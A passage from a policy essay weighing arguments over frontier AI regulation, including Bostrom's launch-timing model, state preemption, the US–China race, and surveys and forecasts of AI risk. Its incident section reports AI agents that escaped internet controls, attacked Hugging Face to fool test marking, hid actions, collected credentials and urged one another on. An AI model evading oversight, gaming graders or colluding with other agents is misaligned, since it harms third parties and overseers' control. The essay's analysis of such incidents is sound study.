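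The record fits some of these predictions. Anthropic's proposed duties resemble its existing practices, and one of the limits it suggests would stop an agency from acting on its own view of a model's danger. But the proposal and the three state laws all exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties. Altman has also moved away from the licensing he asked for in 2023, which would be odd if he had planned to use licences to exclude competitors. Exemptions do not fully answer Ng's worry, though, because a start-up with no duties of its own would still suffer if the rules led a developer to stop releasing the free model on which the start-up had built its product.

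Companies' private conduct would be better evidence. Lobbying records might show a company weakening a bill that it praised in public, or drafts might show that it wrote the exemptions. Once an agency existed, people could count how many of its officials left for industry jobs and how often it ruled against a large developer. The same counts for embedded evaluators would test Karpf's prediction within a few years.

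The companies' self-interest would not show that their warnings are false. If a company would give the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way. Listeners should then look at other evidence, including the views of people with less to gain. Hinton left Google in May 2023 because of his fears about AI, and Bengio has argued for regulation that would restrain the companies. Critics have interests too. Andreessen, for example, invests in AI and would lose money if regulation slowed it. The charge of self-interest is therefore a poor guide to how large the stakes are, though it is a good reason not to let companies write the rules alone.

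### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harms

*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that a focus on extinction distracts people from harms they can already observe. These harms include a hospital missing a patient's sepsis because it trusted a faulty tool, and a person losing insurance or custody of a child because of a bad prediction. The victims often have little political influence, and regulators can help them without a theory of superintelligence.

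One reply is that governments can address both present harms and the risk of a future catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk uses such as medical devices, and the Union also has a safety code for general-purpose models. Some measures serve both purposes, since independent auditors and protected whistleblowers can expose biased systems as well as dangerous ones. Present harms also do not make a catastrophe less likely.

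The objection is stronger when legislators must choose between protections. Congress passes few laws on technology, and its members might trade one protection for another. If a federal law on catastrophic risk also overrode state rules on biased hiring or chatbots for children, people facing those harms would lose protection they already had. Legislators could avoid this by writing the federal law to override only state laws on catastrophic risk.

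## The objection that high stakes favour faster development

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is dangerous enough to justify restrictions. Other critics accept that AI could transform the century and conclude that developers should move faster, because delay may lead to avoidable deaths, lost wealth and weaker military security. These critics deny premise 5 of the stakes-based argument, that precautions do little harm compared with the harm they would avoid.

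### The cost of waiting for a cure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make the dangers of superintelligence widely known with a book in 2014. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want developers to launch it. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

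His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

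(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. If the risk is 20% and a year of research cuts it by a tenth, to 18%, waiting a year improves everyone's chance of surviving the launch by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during the year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also lowers the overall chance of survival by about 2 points. Because the gain and the loss nearly cancel out, the optimal wait in the model is only eight months.

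In general, let *m* be the yearly death rate before the launch, *n* the rate after a successful one, and *k* the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *k*),

or about 18.6% in this example. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
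|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If research would not lower the risk, then under the model, launching immediately is the best choice even at a risk of 80%, because more people would die during the wait.

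In the model, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 today, and 40 are worth about 18. The highest risk of AI catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching then falls from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom also accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. When he adjusts for this, the recommended waits get somewhat longer.

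Bostrom does not rule out a pause. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, much as Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, developers could launch the system immediately, and research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year and much less after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts about 16 months. He advises moving quickly towards the capability and then slowing down before full deployment.

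### What the calculation leaves out

Häggström's reply, *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent the lives of all future generations, whereas a delay would only postpone the benefits to them. Bostrom's own 2003 paper showed that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach, so it is a misreading to cite the 97% figure as his policy recommendation.

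Häggström also points out that Bostrom ignores consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a few companies could launch superintelligence without asking anyone else. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A supporter of faster development could answer that people who die during a delay have not consented to it either. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. But most people can at least influence a delay through their governments, while extinction would be irreversible.

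The calculation is a weaker argument against regulation than it may seem. In the model, about 0.2% of people die of ordinary causes each month, so a test that postponed superintelligence by a month would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe by just over 0.2 percentage points. A duty to report incidents might cause no delay. Bostrom also doubts that AI systems short of superintelligence will quickly reduce death rates, because new medicines need long trials. By his reasoning, holding back an ordinary frontier model for a few weeks would cause few additional deaths. The argument is much stronger against a ban lasting decades.

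Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or it might exempt military projects and push research into them. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively when it ends. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these is, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

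### Permissionless innovation

Bostrom names the benefits he expects, but Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, is more concerned with benefits that nobody can name yet. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a strong case that they will do serious harm. He writes that if governments base policy on the worst cases, many of the best ones will never happen. In the early 1990s, nobody could have listed everything people would build on the internet. A regulator who demanded a justification for each new service would have blocked some useful ones, and the public would never have known what it had missed. Thierer would leave most harms to existing law.

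Swanson, in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment*, applies this history to AI. He credits light regulation for the $3 trillion that America invested in the internet between 1995 and 2025, and notes that American firms plan to invest more than $6 trillion in AI infrastructure over the next five years. He warns that a bureaucratic "safety" mindset could endanger trillions of that investment and tens of trillions in later gains. But he does not estimate how much investment any particular rule would deter. When he wrote, California's transparency law had been in effect for six months, and companies still planned to spend those trillions.

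Thierer is right that people can't see the benefits a rule prevents, but they can't see the disasters it prevents either. After a disaster, courts also can't make a developer pay more than it is worth. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a twentieth of their losses, and knowing this gives the developer too little reason to be careful. Permissionless innovation therefore works much better for most everyday uses of AI than for the catastrophic risks that frontier safety laws address.

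### The dispute over state AI laws

In 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" during which governments would hold off on new AI rules. The House of Representatives went further in May 2025 and passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed in July by 99 votes to 1. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that supporters had warned America would lose the AI race to China without the moratorium.

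President Trump then sought much the same result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast reports that the order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving certain federal broadband funds. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

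Successive House drafts have left states more room to regulate AI. In June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called this a "generational mistake" because it would turn the minimum protection that states now provide into a federal maximum. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would allow stricter state laws even in those areas.

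The technology industry is still asking for one national standard. At a debate on December 1, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, complained that some states require websites to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but leave issues such as children's safety to the states. He objected even to a three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

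Schruers has a good point about laws that make contradictory demands, but the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly differ in how strict they are. A developer can comply with all three by meeting the strictest requirement in each area, although this costs more than following one lenient law.

CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which assumes that businesses would adopt AI faster and become more productive. The federal government usually collects around 17% of national output in taxes, so the estimate implies about $3.3 trillion of extra output over the decade, or nearly 1% of the total. State laws would have to slow AI adoption a great deal to have that effect. The estimate relies on CCIA's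 own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and no independent body has produced a matching figure. Wagener also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few of them set safety rules for frontier developers, so his estimate is weak evidence of what those rules cost.

Some opponents of regulation fear a powerful federal agency more than 50 different state laws. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in March, expects Democrats to create a federal AI department that must approve every frontier model. He thinks officials would use this power to suppress opinions they regard as misinformation. He said this would create a "surveillance and censorship state" with superintelligence at its disposal.

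The main federal bills concern catastrophic risks and give no power over political speech. But Sacks's more general worry is reasonable. On June 12, for example, the Trump administration's Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic says it received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Officials can already act suddenly against a developer, and a law that set clear grounds for such orders and gave a right of appeal could restrain them better than no AI law.

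### The race with China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the argument from rivalry in September. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he concluded, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* quotes him as saying, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." In his view, even America's large defence budget would not protect it in that case.

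Trump has sounded more open to safeguards at some times than at others. In September he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax". In November he told CBS's *60 Minutes* "I don't mind guardrails", but said he did not want rules that would leave America in "a deep second position" (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Later that month, at a summit in Shenzhen, he said AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*). These statements are consistent if he would accept light or voluntary measures, such as the White House accord, and reject anything that slowed development, though he has not said which measures he would consider too strict.

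Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* takes its title from another of Trump's remarks to CBS. The remark is wrong because, since 2023, the Chinese government has required many companies that offer generative AI to the public to complete security assessments and register their algorithms. The government designed these rules largely to control political content, so it would be more accurate to say that China has no equivalent of the safety duties that American advocates want for frontier developers.

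Sacks argues that American rules would address the wrong danger. In May he said that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the American medicines regulator, would be "solving a problem I don't think we have" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*). He said Chinese models would have advanced cyber capabilities within about six months whatever American laboratories did. In June he put America's lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

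Some rules would shorten America's lead more than others. Suppose the lead is six months and both countries advance at the same speed. A law that held back every American model for a month of testing would reduce the lead to five months and keep it there. A law that slowed American progress by 10% would shorten the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in five years. The argument from rivalry is therefore much stronger against limits on the pace of development than against testing before release.

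### Whether racing would make America safer

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". The belief makes sense only if a faster country would gain a lasting lead, regulation would greatly slow it down, and the lead would make it more secure. He thinks all three assumptions are wrong.

He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Swanson, who opposes heavy regulation, agrees that China has nearly caught up. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, denies that too much American regulation is the reason, and he is surely right, since Congress has never passed safety rules for frontier models. Copying is more likely to be part of the explanation. In September, American security agencies said that Chinese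 companies had extracted billions of tokens, the units of text that models process, from leading American models. If rivals learn from those models, faster American progress also gives them better models to copy.

Supporters of faster development can reply that even a short lead could be decisive once AI automates research. If progress became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. But developers would then have the least time to check their systems. A country that won the race with a system it could not control would gain no security and would also endanger its rival.

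Abiri is less convincing when he claims that regulation often speeds up innovation. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD, but a few successful companies don't show what regulation usually does. One of the reviews he cites found that environmental rules generally have only small effects on competitiveness. That weaker finding still helps supporters of light AI rules, who need only show that the rules do little harm.

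A lead can also give a developer time to work on safety. Bostrom thinks that a pause is relatively attractive when the leading developer slows down to take extra precautions but stays ahead. Such a pause needs no new agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's current policy contains a limited promise of this kind. Export controls on chips give American developers more time, so someone can support both the controls and a slower pace at home. In November the Trump administration extended its controls to data centres in five countries that might let Chinese companies use advanced American chips remotely.

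However, a developer has to be willing to use up its lead. Bostrom notes that it is unclear which company is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A developer that always saves its lead for a more dangerous moment may never use any of it for safety.

### Agreements with China and what would test them

Bostrom also describes a limited agreement in which America and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Either side might cheat by training in secret, and accusations of cheating could cause a conflict. A short pause would be easier to check than a permanent ban, and each side would lose less if the other cheated.

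The two governments have started with more modest steps. At their September meeting, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sacks had said in May that such talks were worth exploring, though he expected limited results. These measures do not restrict what either country may build, but they show that rivalry does not rule out cooperation on safety.

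Nobody yet knows how China would respond if America slowed down. Bessent treats China's refusal to pause as certain, but America has not tested this with a serious offer. American behaviour may affect China's. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said in September that China would never allow any country to dominate AI, and that this was why it was so committed to leading. He does not speak for the government, but if its leaders share his view, an American attempt to pull far ahead would make them race harder.

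Researchers could use evidence from companies to measure how many months Chinese developers take to match each new American model, and whether that time increases when American companies stop them from extracting data. A large increase would suggest that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, and that an American slowdown would therefore slow both countries. If the time hardly changed, China could probably continue at full speed alone, and Sacks and Bessent would have a much better case against slowing down.

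The Chinese government's actions would be more informative than its statements. It could report a serious incident through the new channel, make a Chinese developer hold back a model that failed a safety test, or admit inspectors to a large data centre. America could also propose that both countries suspend their largest training runs for one month under inspection. If China refused, America would have lost nothing by offering, and there would be some evidence for Bessent's prediction. If China accepted and then cheated, America would lose about a month of its lead.

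## What surveys, forecasts and incidents show about the stakes

People who want to speed up AI development and people who want to slow it down mostly agree that AI will be powerful, but they disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can measure that likelihood directly, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence by polling experts, scoring forecasts, investigating incidents and checking economic data for signs of change.

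### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey is now three years old. In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they contacted. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Each person saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random:

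| Question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The answers are also inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the group that read about loss of control gave higher figures, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a specific cause seems to have made the outcome feel more probable. The wording may also explain why Tokson and Bengio cited such different survey results.

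Wording changes the dates even more. On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked.

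Critics also object to the mix of respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed an "AI-doomer" point of view. If many unworried researchers did the same, the results would overstate the field's concern.

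AI Impacts, which runs the survey, responds in its *FAQ* to the concern that the sample was skewed towards people already worried about AI. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that committed worriers did not produce the result, but it doesn't show that the 5% is accurate. People who have hardly thought about a question may choose a small round number, and AI Impacts calls the figures rough estimates.

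Who is surveyed can affect the result far more than the response rate does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard University event on AI risk gave a median of around 50% before it began, ten times the researchers' figure. The attendees had chosen to come, and they answered a slightly different question from the one put to the researchers.

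AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 10% of the researchers replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. The median estimate of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, double the figure from the year before. Concern has probably grown but has not doubled, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. In the new survey, 51% of respondents gave an estimate of at least 10%, compared with between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording.

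The expected date for machines that outperform people at every task also moved, from 2047 to 2042. Even this survey predates the events of 2026, and it probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a more recent but much smaller poll from October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

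### What researchers worry about most

Researchers give a very different impression when asked to name the one thing about AI that most worries them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 4,260 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). Another 4% named alignment and control, which was a separate category. Most of the researchers (87%) thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

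O'Donovan and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still worry most about misinformation, because it is already happening, just as someone can worry more about paying the rent than about a house fire and still buy fire insurance. Their survey also has a lower response rate than the one they criticise. They report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

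The two surveys are therefore compatible. Most AI researchers expect good results, worry mainly about people misusing AI, and do not rule out a catastrophe. They disagree about how fast AI should progress. In the 2023 survey, 35% thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, 38% preferred faster progress and 27% the current speed. But 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

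### Experts on a catastrophe by 2030

AI researchers know how models work but may know little about biological weapons or financial crises. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists in AI risk, including policy advisers and people from industry and government. Between September and November 2025, they ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

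Experts considered 24 AI risks over a five-year period. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest estimates, about 21%, were for AI with dangerous capabilities and for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

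These figures are hard to accept at face value. If the risks were independent, the figures would imply at least an 89% chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably linked and say they did not estimate a combined figure. Many of the experts also volunteered, and each rated only risks in their own field, where they may have been especially concerned. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, though for a far worse event, one that kills more than 800 million people.

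The study is most useful for estimating how much precautions would help, which other surveys leave out. The experts estimated each risk again, assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce it. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from about 21% to 12%, and their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell by a similar amount. In the earlier cost formula, that would make *r*, the share of the expected loss that a rule removes, a little over 0.4.

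This is twice the value in the earlier example, but it is not an estimate for any particular law. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions unspecified, so one expert may have imagined incident reports and another a licensing system. They also did not ask which measures would work. The result shows that specialists believe something affordable would help, which is encouraging for supporters of early action, but they cannot use it to decide what to propose.

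### Forecasters with a track record

Knowing a subject does not make a person good at predicting it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament for AI specialists, other experts and "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Months of debate failed to bring the two sides to agreement. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

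Nobody can score those answers yet, but the participants also made short-run predictions, and the institute checked many of them in 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more than the experts. Superforecasters had given about a 2% chance, and experts about 9%, that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians, by 2025. AI systems did so that July. Across all the questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest.

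The AI researchers in the 2023 survey made the same kind of mistake when they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. In May 2026, less than three years later, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

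These errors about how fast AI learns skills such as mathematics weaken any low estimate of risk that depended on slow progress. They weaken an estimate less if it was low for another reason, such as confidence that people would notice a dangerous system and shut it down.

The institute now runs a continuing panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public, who make specific predictions about AI that it can score as they come due. In late spring 2026 it asked them about an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. A Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr calls the panel the best attempt its writer knows of. The article says AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but describes the odds as disturbingly high. The panel's main advantage is that its record will grow, whereas Sarma and colleagues note that forecasters of artificial general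 intelligence still have no completed forecasts to check themselves against.

Some of the most worried experts admit that their estimates have little support. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that such a number should not guide policy. Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. But someone still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to spend money on.

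### Cyber risk after Claude Mythos Preview

The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, found that criminals were already using AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images. These harms are well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Security analyses by AI companies also indicated that criminals and groups associated with governments were using AI to help with cyberattacks. The report describes other risks as more uncertain but possibly severe.

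Claude Mythos Preview soon made the cyber risk much more concrete by showing that AI could find serious software flaws in large numbers. It remained unclear whether the world would become less secure, because the people who repair software can use the same ability.

Attackers seem to have gained something, judging by figures from later in the year, but security has not collapsed. The French technology site Clubic reported in November that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share holds, attackers will have used about 1,400 of this year's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of last year's. Repairs are also slow. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI showed 217 as fixed,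 while the company had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers.

The number of flaws is a poor measure of damage, because one flaw in a hospital system may matter more than a thousand in obscure programs. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that a new model can create work for defenders faster than they can finish it.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The most serious known loss-of-control incident of 2026 began when OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, running them with weaker safeguards than it applies to its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. In July, without being told to attack either company, they broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share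 models and data.

At OpenAI's request, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that 700 of these agents took part in the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Earlier accounts had suggested that only one or two agents were involved (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

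The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated marking worked so that they could fool it. They had already found a way to produce the answers without solving the problems, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the marking to reject those answers. OpenAI's version of the marking did not include the check they were trying to evade, and the attack did not improve their scores.

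The damage was small. The agents obtained limited private data and some login credentials, and copied private test material to a public page. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials, advised its users to replace theirs as a precaution, and informed law enforcement.

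The slow detection is more worrying than the damage. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was and let the tests resume. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that somebody had broken in. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had leaked. OpenAI discovered only on July 20 that its own agents were responsible.

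OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the week from July 7 to July 13, although the agents' unauthorised communication had begun in May. OpenAI also has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders can't easily tell how much those instructions contributed to the behaviour.

### What a small incident implies about a large one

Amodei warns that the incident should not be dismissed just because nobody was hurt or because it happened at a single company. He thinks more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

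In the OpenAI incident, hundreds of agents pursued a goal that no person had given them, divided the work and hid some of what they had done. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One agent paused because it recognised that an attack was probably unauthorised, and another told it to go ahead. The same behaviour could have occurred with an important target. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

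One can also reasonably take a calmer view. The agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so their hacking is less surprising. They were trying to get a better score, not control over people, and they hindered one another. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which suggests that the company could reduce such behaviour by giving agents an acceptable way to give up. Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it was able to stop the tests.

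The disagreement is partly about how to reason from past losses. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, describe a "Lucretius problem", the tendency to judge future risks only by past experience. They borrow a simple model from insurance, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each harmful event:

*X* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of events and each *Z* is the damage from one of them. Small incidents are good evidence about *n*, since they show how often agents escape, but much weaker evidence about the largest possible *Z*. Suppose that one escape in a thousand causes $100 billion of damage and the others cause none. The average damage per escape is then $100 million, but there is a 95% chance that the first 50 escapes will all be harmless. Someone who had seen only those 50 could conclude, with 95% confidence, only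 that at most about 6% of escapes are catastrophic.

The calculation assumes that later escapes will resemble earlier ones. Amodei thinks they will be worse because models are becoming more capable. A sceptic can answer that safeguards are improving too, and OpenAI has tightened its own since July. The dispute depends on whether dangerous abilities or safeguards improve faster, which a series of incidents could settle but a single one cannot. The sceptics would have a much stronger case if incidents became rarer and companies caught them within hours, provided that the agents were not just getting better at hiding.

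Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to study disasters that have never happened. One team would write detailed scenarios, and insurance specialists would separately estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb at a specific street corner in Atlanta. Describing each step can make a vague fear look more or less plausible. But the estimates would still be judgements, and insurers have far less experience with runaway AI agents than with bombs.

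### Economic effects so far

Economic statistics so far show little of the effect they should show if AI were already changing society as much as the industrial revolution did. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% over the previous year, at the low end of the range for the past two years. Productivity growing at that rate would double in about 33 years, while the economy would double in less than three at the 30% annual growth that Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested.

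Total output has grown faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate. Axios attributed the upward revision partly to business investment driven by the AI build-out. This investment is spending on AI rather than a gain from using it, since building a data centre adds to output in the year of construction even if the centre is never used profitably.

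The clearest sign of disruption is among young workers. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something besides AI therefore probably caused part of the decline.

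Even if AI caused all of it, the Stanford figure would describe only one age group in certain occupations. The evidence counts against any claim that AI is already transforming the whole economy. We can infer much less from it about the next few years, because two very different theories both predict small effects now. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small effects because organisations take decades to adapt. People who expect an intelligence explosion do so because AI would first speed up research inside AI companies. Until the wider economy changes, only measurements of the pace of that research, such as METR's at Anthropic, can distinguish between the theories.

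### Which premises the evidence supports

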